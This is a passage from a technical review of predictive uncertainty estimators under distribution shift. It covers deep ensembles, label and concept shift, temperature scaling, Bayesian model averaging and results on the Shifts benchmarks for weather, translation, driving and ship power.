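The conventional ensemble was worse calibrated than dropout and much worse calibrated than a single LoRA network. Its members all started from the same pre-trained weights and stayed close to them, so they disagreed less than networks with separate random starts would. BatchEnsemble had the lowest accuracy of the ensemble methods, at 68.8%. The LoRA ensemble was underconfident, and averaging its members' predictions made this worse because averaging raised accuracy faster than confidence.

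This does not strictly count as a failed replication, since the networks had a different training history and the table reports results on undamaged images. Both ensembles also still have better Brier scores than their single counterparts. Mühlematter and colleagues report that the LoRA ensemble kept its lead in accuracy and calibration on the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The experiment does undermine the habit of treating "deep ensemble" as one method with one rank. Ensembles of networks with separate random starts and ensembles of fine-tuned copies share a name and a formula but can differ widely in calibration.

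Other comparisons find smaller or inconsistent differences. In *Lost in the Folds* (2026), a study of medical image segmentation, deep ensembles were better calibrated than ensembles whose members trained on different parts of the data, but neither kind was consistently ahead under shift. *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes* (2025) compared a deep ensemble with two layered versions of the Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that predicts from the similarity between cases. As the artificial shift grew, the ensemble remained the most accurate on the ESR classification task. On the CASP regression task, its error was stable but consistently higher than that of the better Gaussian process model. These accuracy and error results do not directly measure the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

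Researchers still test new estimators first on CIFAR-10-C. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* compares how well its own method and six others separate corrupted from clean photographs, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (higher is better). At the lowest intensity, the new method scored 58.8 and an older rival 59.0. At the highest, the new method led with 79.7 against 78.7, while ordinary softmax confidence reached 75.0 and beat three of the purpose-built methods. These gaps are small compared with the changes in ranking between data sets in the 2019 results. To show that they matter outside the benchmark, developers would also have to run the same estimators on natural shifts, as Seligmann and colleagues did when they tested Bayesian methods on both CIFAR-10-C and WILDS, a collection of data sets from real applications.

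## Theoretical reasons for a ranking to change

The corruption tests contain only covariate shift, whereas natural shifts usually involve label and concept shift too. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) found that across 15 tabular prediction tasks, accuracy before the shift and the change in label frequencies together explained 99% of the variance in accuracy after it. This correlation does not prove that label shift caused the losses, but it is a reason to doubt rankings from tests in which label frequencies stay the same.

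### Label shift

Suppose a model is calibrated in a hospital where half the patients have a disease, and it gives one patient a risk of 0.80. Bayes' rule splits the patient's odds of disease into two factors:

odds(ill | x) = [p(x | ill) / p(x | healthy)] · [p(ill) / p(healthy)]

The odds are 0.80/0.20 = 4 and the second factor is 1, so the first factor is 4. Under label shift, ill patients look the same in every hospital, and so do healthy ones, so the first factor stays at 4. If 10% of patients in the second hospital have the disease, the second factor is 0.10/0.90 = 1/9. The patient's odds are then 4/9, and the correct risk is 4/13, or about 0.31.

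The same rule works for any number of labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, write it with a weight w(y) for each label, which is its new frequency divided by its old one:

p_new(y | x) = w(y) · p_old(y | x) / Σₖ w(k) · p_old(k | x)

In the example, w is 0.2 for ill and 1.8 for healthy, which again gives 0.16/0.52 = 0.31.

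The patient's record contains no sign of the error. The first hospital saw many such records, so this one's distance to the training data would be small. Every member of an ensemble trained there learned the 50% base rate, so five good members would all output about 0.80 and their disagreement would be close to zero. Better training does not help either. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a model that outputs the exact probabilities for its training data, then raised the frequency of one label from 50% to 80%. Cases with an output of 0.5 should then get 0.8 according to the formula.

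The usual calibration score can also fail to detect label shift. Suppose the model gives every patient a risk of either 0.80 or 0.20, and the second hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill.

| Predicted risk | Ill | Healthy | Actual share ill | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80 | 180 | 31% | 80 of 260 |
| 0.20 | 20 | 720 | 3% | 720 of 740 |

The model gives each of its 1,000 predictions a confidence of 0.80, and 800 are right, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Yet fewer than a third of the patients it calls ill are ill. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) distinguishes confidence calibration, which concerns only the top label, from classwise calibration, which checks every label separately. Only a classwise check detects the problem in this example.

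The shift also makes the ranking of cases by confidence less accurate. A patient with a risk of 0.90 in the first hospital has odds of 9, which fall to 1 in the second, a risk of 0.50. The uncorrected model would still place this patient among its most confident predictions. All estimators that learned the old base rate have this problem, so how they rank against each other after a label shift may depend almost entirely on which of them had earlier errors that happen to offset the shift.

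The correction needs the new label frequencies, which a user can estimate without new labels. In the example, the model flags 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. If it flags 26% of patients in the second hospital, the share q of ill patients solves 0.80q + 0.20(1 − q) = 0.26, so q is 0.10. This estimate works only if the shift is a pure label shift.

The correction can also magnify earlier calibration errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that, even with exact weights, the error after correction can be up to 2κ times the error before the shift, where κ is the largest weight divided by the smallest. In the example κ is 9, so an error of 0.01 could grow to as much as 0.18. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that an older method of estimating the new frequencies outperformed two later ones when the network was recalibrated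 first.

*AdapTable* (Kim, Kim et al., 2024) reports a similar dependence in a dataset of home-equity loans. Recalibrating each prediction and then adjusting for label frequencies raised the model's score from 47.6 to 63.7. With ideal confidences, high for right predictions and low for wrong ones, the score reached 90.1. Computing those confidences requires the labels, but the gap suggests that an estimator may rank higher after a base-rate correction than before it.

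Conformal prediction can also be adapted to label shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that ordinary conformal sets missed their target coverage under label shift, both in a simulation and on a table of wine ratings. Computing a separate threshold for each label restores the guarantee without an estimate of the new label frequencies, but it produces larger sets and requires enough held-out examples of every label. If the labels are easy to tell apart, ordinary conformal sets lose little coverage.

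### Concept shift

Two hospitals could have patients with exactly the same distribution of records but define sepsis differently. An estimator that computes its score from the record and the trained model must give the same scores in both. If the scores match the errors in one hospital, they cannot match them in the other for patients whose label differs between the two definitions. This applies to softmax confidence, ensemble disagreement and distance to the training data, and adding ensemble members or approximating the posterior better does not change it. Only labelled outcomes from the second hospital, or outside knowledge such as a notice of the new definition, can reveal the difference. Podkopaev and Ramdas call reasoning about uncertainty on new data "hopeless" without information about the type of shift.

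Concept shift can occur when a variable missing from the data affects the outcome and its distribution changes, even if the outcome is defined the same way. In Kim and colleagues' example, men and women with the same cholesterol, blood pressure, age and smoking history have different risks of heart disease. Suppose a table has no column for sex, and patients with a certain record have a 10% risk if they are women and a 20% risk if they are men. If half of these patients are men, the correct risk for the record is 15%. If 90% are men, it is 19%. The relation between the recorded inputs and the outcome has changed, even though the risk for each sex has not. Tables are probably more prone to this than photographs, because a photograph of a cat usually shows everything that determines the label, whereas a table contains only the columns someone chose to record.

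Concept shift can change the ranking of estimators even though none of them detects it. Suppose two estimators are attached to the same predictions, 90% of which are right. Estimator A has an average confidence of 90% and estimator B has an average of 84%, so A is better calibrated. A new labelling rule then lowers accuracy to 82% without changing any input. Both confidences stay the same, so A is now overconfident by 8 percentage points and B by only 2. B now ranks first because it was underconfident before the shift.

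A hospital that defines labels differently may also use different equipment, and the equipment may increase ensemble disagreement. This increase would be a useful warning, but its size would not indicate how many labels had changed.

### Averaging and confidence

An ensemble's confidence is the average probability that its members give to the label the ensemble chooses. Each member gives at least as much probability to its own top label as to the ensemble's. Wu and Gales (2021) point out in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that the ensemble therefore cannot be more confident than its members are on average. If one member gives "ill" a probability of 0.9 and another gives "ill" 0.4 and "not ill" 0.6, their mean confidence is 0.75, but the ensemble chooses "ill" with a confidence of 0.65.

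Whether lower confidence improves calibration depends on how the single network's confidence compared with its accuracy before averaging. The table shows two invented data sets on which averaging raises accuracy by 0.01 and lowers confidence by 0.05.

| Data set | Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Single network | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| First | Ensemble | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
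| Second | Single network | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Second | Ensemble | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.08 |

By calibration error, the ensemble wins on the first data set and loses on the second.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, prove a more exact version for two labels. Their score is positive for overconfident models, negative for underconfident ones and zero for calibrated ones. An ensemble's score equals the average score of its members minus a term that grows with their disagreement, so calibrated members that disagree at all produce an underconfident ensemble. The same applies to other methods that average predictions. Training on blended pairs of images tends to make networks underconfident. With networks trained this way, averaging 20 dropout models raised ECE on CIFAR-100 from 4.9% to 9.1%, and averaging 20 SWAG models raised it from 3.3% to 5.5%.

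Wu and Gales add that if average confidence equals accuracy for the ensemble and for each of its members, the ensemble cannot be more accurate than its members are on average. So if the members are calibrated in this way and combining them improves accuracy, the ensemble must be underconfident.

Both papers recommend averaging first and then fitting a temperature to the average. For an ensemble of small convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, Wu and Gales report an ECE of 11.6% without scaling, 3.2% after scaling each member separately and 2.2% after scaling the average. A user can therefore combine ensembles with temperature scaling, although corruption benchmarks often list them as competing methods.

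This mechanism fits the results on corrupted images, where single networks become more overconfident as the corruption gets worse. Rahaman and Thiery also found more overconfidence on images further from the training set. But a natural shift need not make a model more overconfident. Kim and colleagues show both overconfident and underconfident models on tabular data, and averaging would make the underconfident ones worse calibrated.

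### The effect of a single temperature

With two labels, temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the odds by T:

log(p′/(1 − p′)) = (1/T) · log(p/(1 − p))

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive constant T, which keeps the logits in the same order. In a binary classifier with T = 2, confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.81, 0.67 and 0.60. Since neither the errors nor the order of the cases changes, temperature scaling can move a model from last to first by ECE without changing the area under its retention curve (R-AUC).

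Temperature scaling cannot correct for label shift, because no temperature can move a probability from above one half to below it, such as from 0.80 to 0.31.

With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change how cases rank by confidence. A case with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 has higher confidence than one with 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01. At T = 2, their confidences become 0.46 and 0.51. The flattening lowers the first case's confidence more because two other labels have substantial probability, whereas the second case has only one.

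Ensembles are a further exception. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that applying one shared temperature to each member before averaging keeps every member's label but can change the ensemble's. For example, three members might assign probabilities of 0.999, 0.20 and 0.20 to a label, which average 0.47. At T = 2 these become 0.97, 0.33 and 0.33, which average 0.55, so the ensemble now chooses that label. The invariance therefore holds for ensembles only if the user scales the average.

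### Ensembles from one pretrained model

Averaging helps only as far as the members make different errors. If each member's error has variance σ² and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, the error of an average of M members has this variance:

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

Averaging ten independent ensemble members cuts the variance to a tenth of a single member's. If the members have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, averaging ten leaves 91% of the variance, and averaging a hundred still leaves just over 90%.

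Members that start from the same pretrained network can be this similar. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) lists three sources of difference between fine-tuning runs of the language model BERT: the random initialization of the last, task-specific layer, the order of the training examples, and dropout. Fine-tuning leaves the weights close to their starting values, as with the image networks of Mühlematter and colleagues, so the gain from ensembling BERT tends to be marginal. Adding strong noise to the weights makes the members differ but reduces accuracy.

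Freezing the shared network and training only several output layers restricts the ensemble members further. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) explains that the output layers then receive the same features, labels and training objective, so they may learn nearly the same function even if their weights differ. Sharing weights can have the same effect without pretraining. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, the members of BatchEnsemble hardly disagreed on clean, corrupted or unfamiliar images.

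The 2019 ranking may therefore not apply to large language models, which users nearly always fine-tune from one pretrained network. Seligmann and colleagues report that ensembles failed in that setting.

### Exact Bayesian averaging under covariate shift

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) tested whether a method closer to the true posterior copes better with unfamiliar inputs, as one might expect. They compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow sampling method that approximates the posterior far more accurately than the usual shortcuts, with ordinary training, which finds a single setting of the model's parameters with high posterior probability, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution.

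On clean CIFAR-10 photographs, the Bayesian average was over five percentage points more accurate than the MAP solution. On heavily pixelated photographs, its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for MAP. On handwritten digits with added fog or brightness, one version of the Bayesian average did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten MAP networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

The corner pixels of the digit images explain how this happens. They are black, with a value of zero, in every training image.

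1. The network multiplies each corner pixel by a weight. Since the pixel is always zero, the weight has no effect on any training prediction.
2. The data therefore say nothing about the weight, and its posterior equals its prior, usually a Gaussian around zero.
3. HMC draws the weight at random from that Gaussian. Ordinary training penalises large weights and so pulls it to zero.
4. When noise brightens the corner of a test image, the Bayesian network multiplies the noise by random weights and passes the result on. The MAP network ignores it.

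Izmailov and colleagues prove the same result for any linear dependence in the inputs. If all training inputs satisfy Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ = c₀ for some constants, the corresponding combination of first-layer weights keeps its prior distribution, and the Bayesian average is sensitive to test inputs that break the equation. Noise tends to break such equations. The Bayesian networks did best on rotated and shifted images, which tend to still satisfy them.

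Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is roughly a MAP solution. SWAG and dropout also benefit because they stay close to ordinary training. The protection comes mainly from the penalty on large weights. Without this penalty, unused weights would keep their random starting values.

Tables contain such dependencies by design. If three countries are coded as three columns of zeros and ones, the columns add up to one in every training row. A customer from a fourth country, coded as three zeros, makes them add up to zero. A laboratory test that the first hospital never ordered, recorded as zero throughout, would act like a black corner pixel. The theorem suggests that exact Bayesian averaging would be fragile here, although Izmailov and colleagues tested only images.

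The experiments also mostly measured accuracy. Random weights make the sampled networks disagree, which lowers confidence too, so a drop in accuracy does not show how good the uncertainty estimates are. HMC takes so much compute that the experiments were limited to small networks. Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training inputs do not vary. This prior made the Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles on many of the shifts, but they still did worse than MAP on images with altered contrast.

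Closeness to the posterior is a poor predictor of performance under shift. Seligmann and colleagues found that several modern approximations matched HMC more closely than deep ensembles did. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) compared large plain ensembles with ensembles of approximate Bayesian networks. The plain ensembles did better on in-distribution data, but the Bayesian ones did better on out-of-distribution tests.

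### The case for a stable ranking

Some advantages of ensembles should persist under almost any shift. Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score are convex, so the loss of an ensemble's averaged prediction is never higher than the average loss of its members. *JUCAL* (2026) shows this for the log-likelihood. The result holds for each case whatever the true label, so it still holds under label and concept shift.

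An ensemble's Brier score is lower than its members' average score by exactly the variance of their probabilities, summed over the labels. Suppose two members give "ill" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. If the patient is ill, their Brier scores average 0.10 and the ensemble scores 0.08. If the patient is healthy, their scores average 1.30 and the ensemble scores 1.28. The gain is 0.02 in both cases. If the members all give the same wrong probabilities, the gain is zero. The guarantee compares an ensemble only with its own average member, not with dropout, boosted trees or a well-tuned single network of another kind.

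Ensembles should help most where unfamiliar inputs make the members disagree. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, tested this on simulations of the Pacific climate. They trained 100 networks on the simulated years 1850 to 1949 to predict the phase of El Niño up to 24 months ahead from ocean temperatures, ocean heat and wind. They applied the networks to other simulation runs up to 2098 under a strong warming scenario. They subtracted the average warming from the inputs, so the shift was in the pattern of variation around it.

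Disagreement among the ensemble's members rose with the errors as the simulated climate changed, and the ensemble's advantage over its average member grew with the disagreement. The members' average entropy, a measure of noise in the outcome, became less reliable. This is good evidence that an ensemble can detect a shift that nobody designed to test estimators, in data very different from photographs. However, the data were simulated, with complete records and one consistent definition of El Niño, and the shift was mostly in the inputs. These conditions are less likely to hold in hospital records.

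### Predictions for natural shifts

The arguments on both sides lead to predictions that studies of real shifts can contradict.

1. Ensembles should keep their lead over comparable single networks by Brier score and negative log-likelihood. The lead should be large where the members disagree and close to zero where outcomes changed but inputs did not.
2. By ECE, ensembles should beat single networks that are clearly overconfident on the shifted data and lose to those that are calibrated or underconfident. The signed calibration error of the single network should predict which happens.
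3. Rankings by calibration should transfer less well than rankings by retention, because averaging and temperature scaling can change confidence a great deal while leaving the order of cases much the same. In tasks with two labels, temperature scaling should not change R-AUC at all.
4. Ensembles fine-tuned from one pretrained model should gain less than ensembles with separate random starts, even on the same shifted data.
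5. Where the frequency of outcomes changed most, correcting the base rate should improve calibration more than replacing one estimator with another.
6. Disagreement should find errors better after a change of device or climate than after a change in how people define or record the outcome. If it worked equally well after both, changes of definition would usually leave traces in the inputs, and the limit on detecting concept shift would matter less in practice.

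## The Shifts benchmarks from weather, translation, driving and shipping

Shifts is a benchmark that tests uncertainty estimators on data from commercial services. Malinin and colleagues released it in 2021 and used data from the Russian technology company Yandex for three tasks: correcting weather forecasts, translating English into Russian, and predicting how vehicles near a self-driving car will move. Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Shifts 2.0*, added data on a cargo ship's engine power and a set of brain scans.

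Each task has a familiar test set, which resembles the training data, and a shifted one.

| Task | Training data | Shifted test data | Test cases, familiar and shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 3.1 million rows from September to early April, in tropical, dry and mild climates | May to July, in snowy and polar climates | 561,105 and 576,626 |
| Translation | 62 million sentence pairs, mainly news and parliamentary text | comments from the discussion site Reddit | 3,000 and 3,063 |
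| Driving | 388,406 scenes from Moscow without rain or snow | Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, in any weather | 26,865 and 9,939 |
| Ship power | 530,706 one-minute records with wind below 19 knots | the latest records, with wind of 19 to 40 knots | 47,227 and 47,227 |

Most scores pool the two test sets, and the models have no information about which cases are shifted. Malinin and colleagues argue that a model can do well on some shifted cases and badly on rare cases of a familiar kind. They therefore want its uncertainty to rise with its errors, whether or not a case is shifted.

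### Scores that combine accuracy and uncertainty

The main score is R-AUC, which mixes the size of a model's errors with how well its uncertainties rank them. A short calculation separates the two. If the uncertainties contain no information about the errors, handing half of the cases to an expert removes half of the total error on average. The retention curve is then a straight line, and R-AUC is half the mean error. Dividing by this value gives a ratio:

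ratio to random order = R-AUC / (mean error / 2)

A model with a mean squared error of 4 and useless uncertainties has an R-AUC of 2. Its R-AUC would fall to 1.5 if its error fell to 3 and its uncertainties stayed useless, or if its error stayed at 4 and its uncertainties improved enough. R-AUC alone therefore doesn't show which of the two improved. The ratio of R-AUC to the value it would have with useless uncertainties is 1 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. The Shifts papers do not report this ratio, but readers can calculate it from the figures they give. It is best for comparing models on the same task, because its lowest possible value depends on how unequal the errors are.

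The second score, F1-AUC, uses a limit on the acceptable error, such as one degree for temperature. The analyst marks the most certain predictions as acceptable and computes F1, which is high when most of the marked predictions are within the limit and most of the predictions within the limit are marked. Repeating this for every possible number of marked predictions gives a curve, and a larger area under it is better. When most errors are of similar size, F1-AUC depends more on the ranking than R-AUC does, but a more accurate model still has an advantage.

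For telling shifted cases from familiar ones, Malinin and colleagues use AUROC, where 50% is no better than chance.

### Weather forecasts

The full weather data contain 10 million rows from about 8,000 stations and cover September 2018 to September 2019. Each row has 123 inputs, most of them outputs of three physical forecasting systems, so a model mainly learns to correct existing forecasts. The model predicts either the temperature or one of nine classes of cloud and precipitation.

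The forecasts of an ensemble of ten CatBoost models (a kind of gradient boosting) had a root mean squared error of 1.52 degrees on familiar data and 2.37 on shifted data. When Malinin and colleagues added the missing climates to the training data, the error on the shifted set fell to 2.26 degrees. Adding the missing months instead helped more, reducing it to 2.16, and adding both reduced it to 2.04. If this last setting contains no shift, as they label it, about 60% of the original gap exists because these places and months are harder to forecast.

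Besides CatBoost, they tested FT-Transformer, a transformer network for tabular data. The table gives the results for temperature, with R-AUC and the ratio computed on the pooled test data.

| Model | Error, familiar (degrees) | Error, shifted (degrees) | R-AUC | Ratio to random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, single | 1.60 | 2.60 | 2.320 | 0.99 |
| CatBoost, ensemble of ten | 1.52 | 2.37 | 1.335 | 0.67 |
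| Transformer, single | 1.62 | 2.40 | 1.386 | 0.66 |
| Transformer with dropout | 1.59 | 2.34 | 1.321 | 0.65 |
| Transformer, deep ensemble | 1.51 | 2.24 | 1.168 | 0.63 |
| Both ensembles combined | 1.48 | 2.25 | 1.151 | 0.63 |

The CatBoost ensemble cut R-AUC by 42%, mostly through better ranking. But the single CatBoost model left a lot of room for improvement, since its uncertainties ranked the squared errors hardly better than chance. A single transformer came close to the CatBoost ensemble. Ensembling the transformer lowered R-AUC by only 16%, and about three quarters of that gain came from smaller errors. The benefit of ensembling therefore depended heavily on how good the individual models' uncertainty estimates already were.

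*Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (Lakara, Seth and colleagues, 2021) gives further evidence that the single CatBoost model had poor uncertainties. On the development data, which also mixed familiar and shifted rows, ranking the model's errors by its predicted variance gave an R-AUC of 1.887. That is close to the 1.953 from the variance between members, which is zero for every case when there is only one model and so carries no information about the errors.

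They also checked calibration, which the R-AUC does not measure. They grouped the forecasts by predicted variance and compared the typical error in each group with the predicted spread. The average gap was 3.55 times the predicted spread for the single model and 1.08 times for the ensemble. A group's gap can exceed its predicted spread only if its errors are more than twice as large as predicted, so both models must have been strongly overconfident in at least some groups, though the ensemble much less so.

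For precipitation, the CatBoost ensemble's accuracy fell from 68.2% on familiar data to 46.7% on shifted data. Ensembling reduced R-AUC from 0.180 to 0.164, a much smaller improvement than for temperature.

#### Finding errors and finding shifted data

Malinin and colleagues compared several measures of an ensemble's uncertainty on two tasks. Besides total variance, they used two measures of knowledge uncertainty. The first is the variance of the members' means. The second, expected pairwise KL divergence (EPKL), averages how far each member's predicted distribution is from every other member's, so it also reflects disagreement about the spread of those distributions.

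| Ensemble and measure, temperature | Finding acceptable forecasts (F1-AUC) | Finding shifted data (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, total variance | 52.4% | 66.0% |
| CatBoost, variance of means | 49.8% | 78.3% |
| CatBoost, EPKL | 50.4% | 79.9% |
| Transformer, total variance | 53.8% | 65.0% |
| Transformer, variance of means | 51.8% | 68.8% |
| Transformer, EPKL | 53.6% | 67.7% |

Total uncertainty was best for finding errors, while disagreement among ensemble members was best for finding shifted data. The CatBoost models for precipitation showed the same pattern. An unfamiliar climate makes the members disagree, but many forecasts there are still good, and changeable weather causes errors in familiar climates too. Disagreement is therefore more useful for monitoring whether the data have changed, and total uncertainty is a better starting point for choosing which forecasts to check.

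Disagreement detected shifted rows 14 percentage points better than total variance in the CatBoost ensemble, but only about 4 points better in the transformer ensemble. The transformers made better forecasts and ranked their errors better, but were worse at detecting shifted rows.

Whether total uncertainty is better at finding errors also depends on the score. Lakara and colleagues applied the same measures to a CatBoost ensemble on the development data and found an R-AUC of 1.271 for total variance and 1.227 for EPKL, where lower is better. Total variance did better on F1-AUC. R-AUC uses squared error, so a few very bad forecasts weigh heavily, and these may be concentrated in unfamiliar climates. F1-AUC counts every error above one degree equally. The published R-AUC of the baseline ensemble on these data is also 1.227, so it probably comes from EPKL, although Shifts names total variance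 as the measure.

Lakara and colleagues propose a measure that more than halves R-AUC, to 0.584. Its formula includes the squared distance between a value x and the predicted mean. If x is the observed temperature, the measure contains the error it is supposed to predict, so a forecaster could not compute it in advance.

#### The forecasting challenge

Yandex ran a public competition on the benchmark in 2021. *More layers! End-to-end regression and uncertainty on tabular data with deep learning* (Bondarenko, 2021) reports that the organisers' CatBoost ensemble finished 55th of 73 entries on the weather task. Bondarenko's entries took the first three places, the best with an R-AUC of 1.141, against 1.335 for the ensemble.

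The winning entry averaged 20 neural networks, each with 18 hidden layers and trained on a different part of the data. Every network predicted a mean and a spread for the temperature, and an additional training task taught it to group rows with similar temperatures. The leading entries were close together, and the fourth- and fifth-place entries scored 1.158 and 1.159. The combination of CatBoost and transformers in the table above scored 1.151, which would have placed third.

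Bondarenko attributes the result to how the models extrapolate. A decision tree predicts a constant value beyond the range of its training data, while a neural network can continue a trend. His demonstration uses an invented data set, but the benchmark results fit the explanation. The single CatBoost model and the single transformer were about equally accurate on familiar data, and the transformer was 0.2 degrees better on shifted data. The challenge is much more informative about the choice of model than about the choice of estimator, because the winning entry and the baseline were both ensembles that predicted a Gaussian, and Bondarenko gives no separate result for the quality of the uncertainty.

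### Translation from news to Reddit

The translation models learned from mostly formal, correct text. The shifted test set consists of Reddit comments with slang, emojis, spelling mistakes and missing punctuation. Professional editors corrected a copy of each comment before translators put it into Russian, so the reference translations are sound. The models, however, received the uncorrected English.

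Malinin and colleagues compared single transformers with an ensemble of three. Each system produced five candidate translations per sentence and gave each candidate a confidence. The researchers scored the candidates from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the reference translation and averaged the scores, weighted by confidence.

| System | Score, news | Score, Reddit | R-AUC | AUROC for shifted data |
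|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single transformer | 30.4 | 23.2 | 34.80 | 79.2% |
| Ensemble of three | 30.9 | 23.6 | 34.57 | 80.1% |

The error here is 100 minus the score. The ensemble lowered the mean error over both test sets by 0.44 points, and half of that reduction, 0.22, nearly equals the 0.23 drop in R-AUC. The ratio to random order was 0.95 for both systems, so by this measure the ensemble translated slightly better but did not rank its errors any better.

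A ratio of 0.95 may look worse than it is. The mean error was about 73, partly because a good translation can use different words from the reference. If most sentences had errors close to that mean, even a perfect ranking could not have reduced R-AUC much. F1-AUC, which is less affected by this, rose from 0.37 to 0.38.

The confidences assigned to the candidate translations had more room for improvement. If the ensemble had always given full weight to the best of its five candidates, its mean score would have been 33.3 instead of 27.2. Detecting Reddit comments was easier, and a single model did it nearly as well as the ensemble.

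### Vehicles in new cities

Each driving scene lasts ten seconds. A model receives a map and the movements of all road users in the first five seconds, and predicts where a chosen vehicle will go in the next five. Yandex chose many scenes where its own prediction system had made mistakes, so the average error is not typical of ordinary traffic.

A vehicle at a T-junction may turn left or right. A model can score well on average distance by predicting the middle path, straight ahead, where there is no road. Malinin and colleagues therefore use a corrected negative log-likelihood (cNLL), which is low if the model gives substantial confidence to at least one path close to the real one. In their simplified example, where the true positions are around −10 and 10, predicting both positions gives a cNLL of 1.09, and predicting 0 gives 50.75.

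They tested two kinds of network. Behavioural cloning (BC) imitates recorded paths step by step, and the deep imitative model (DIM) generates paths by transforming random noise. The ensembles combined the networks as follows:

1. Each network proposes ten paths.
2. Every network computes the log-probability of every proposed path.
3. The ensemble averages these values for each path and keeps the five highest.
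4. The five averages determine the confidences of the paths, and a low overall average means high uncertainty about the vehicle.

| Model | Mean cNLL | R-AUC, cNLL | Ratio to random order | R-AUC, distance | AUROC for shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC, one network | 67.9 | 12.91 | 0.38 | 0.293 | 52.8% |
| BC, five networks | 65.2 | 10.57 | 0.32 | 0.258 | 52.1% |
| DIM, one network | 55.6 | 14.32 | 0.52 | 0.458 | 51.8% |
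| DIM, five networks | 56.7 | 15.16 | 0.53 | 0.411 | 50.9% |

An ensemble of five networks reduced BC's errors and improved its ranking. For DIM, the ensemble made both slightly worse when measured by cNLL, but improved R-AUC when the error was the distance from the real path. The convexity guarantee for ensembles does not rule out the worse cNLL, because it applies to averaged probabilities, and this procedure selects paths instead of averaging the networks' full predictions.

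DIM had the lower mean cNLL and BC the lower R-AUC, so BC was better at recognising its own bad predictions.

A single BC network with dropout had an R-AUC of 10.22, better than an ensemble of five without it. Its ratio to random order was 0.33, practically the same as the ensemble's, so its advantage came from a lower mean cNLL (62.5), not better uncertainty estimates. The best BC result, 9.39, came from three dropout networks and a more cautious rule that penalizes paths on which the networks disagree.

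None of these models could distinguish the new cities from Moscow. Malinin and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about drivers' intentions is high everywhere and hides the effect of the shift. Later work shows that the inputs contained usable signs of the shift. The method in *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) reached an AUROC of 71.0% on this task, compared with 56.8% for an earlier method that models the network's internal features.

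They kept the trained network fixed and added a second output stage, which predicts the later half of the observed five seconds from the earlier half. The later half is already known, so they can compute the error immediately. The shift score is the size of this error's gradient with respect to the last layer's input. Using the error itself as the score reached only 51.0%, no better than the 2021 baselines. The result is about detecting shifted scenes, and the weather data show that a measure can be good at that but worse at finding errors.

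### Ship power on real and simulated voyages

The ship data are sensor readings taken every minute for four years on one cargo vessel. A model predicts engine power from 11 inputs, including speed, draught, wind, waves, currents and the time since the last cleaning in dry dock. Marine growth on the hull slowly increases the power needed at a given speed, sensors drift, and the inputs omit water temperature and salinity. The relation between inputs and power can therefore change, which makes this a case of concept shift as well as covariate shift.

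The split by date is close to what a shipping company would face, but the split by wind is more artificial because the company would normally train on data from any storms its ship had already sailed through.

Malinin and colleagues compared a plain network, dropout, variational inference, and a "symbolic" network with built-in physical rules, such as the cubic relation between speed and power. They also built an ensemble of ten models of each kind. Every model predicted a mean and a spread.

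They then repeated the test with simulated power values. A physical model of the ship computed the power for the recorded conditions, and they added noise that grew with power and wind. Another simulated set of 2.5 million rows combines conditions at random, including pairs that rarely occur at sea, such as high speed in a storm.

The table gives R-AUC in units of 100,000 kW². The first and third columns of results pool familiar and shifted records.

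| Estimator | Real, all | Real, shifted | Simulated voyages | Random conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 10.97 | 15.68 | 4.49 | 5.27 |
| Dropout | 10.00 | 14.46 | 4.54 | 5.39 |
| Variational inference | 9.57 | 14.58 | 4.33 | 4.53 |
| Symbolic network | 17.51 | 27.85 | 5.13 | 4.55 |
| Ensemble of plain networks | 9.52 | 14.00 | 4.32 | 4.20 |
| Ensemble with dropout | 9.28 | 13.59 | 4.47 | 4.97 |
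| Ensemble with variational inference | 9.13 | 14.07 | 4.29 | 4.32 |
| Ensemble of symbolic networks | 13.56 | 22.56 | 5.09 | 4.41 |

On all real records, the ensemble with variational inference ranked first, followed by the ensembles with dropout, plain networks and symbolic networks. On the shifted records alone, dropout ranked first and variational inference third. The gaps between them are small. Across training runs, the R-AUC of individual networks on the shifted records had a standard deviation of 2.16 for plain networks and above 1 for dropout and variational inference.

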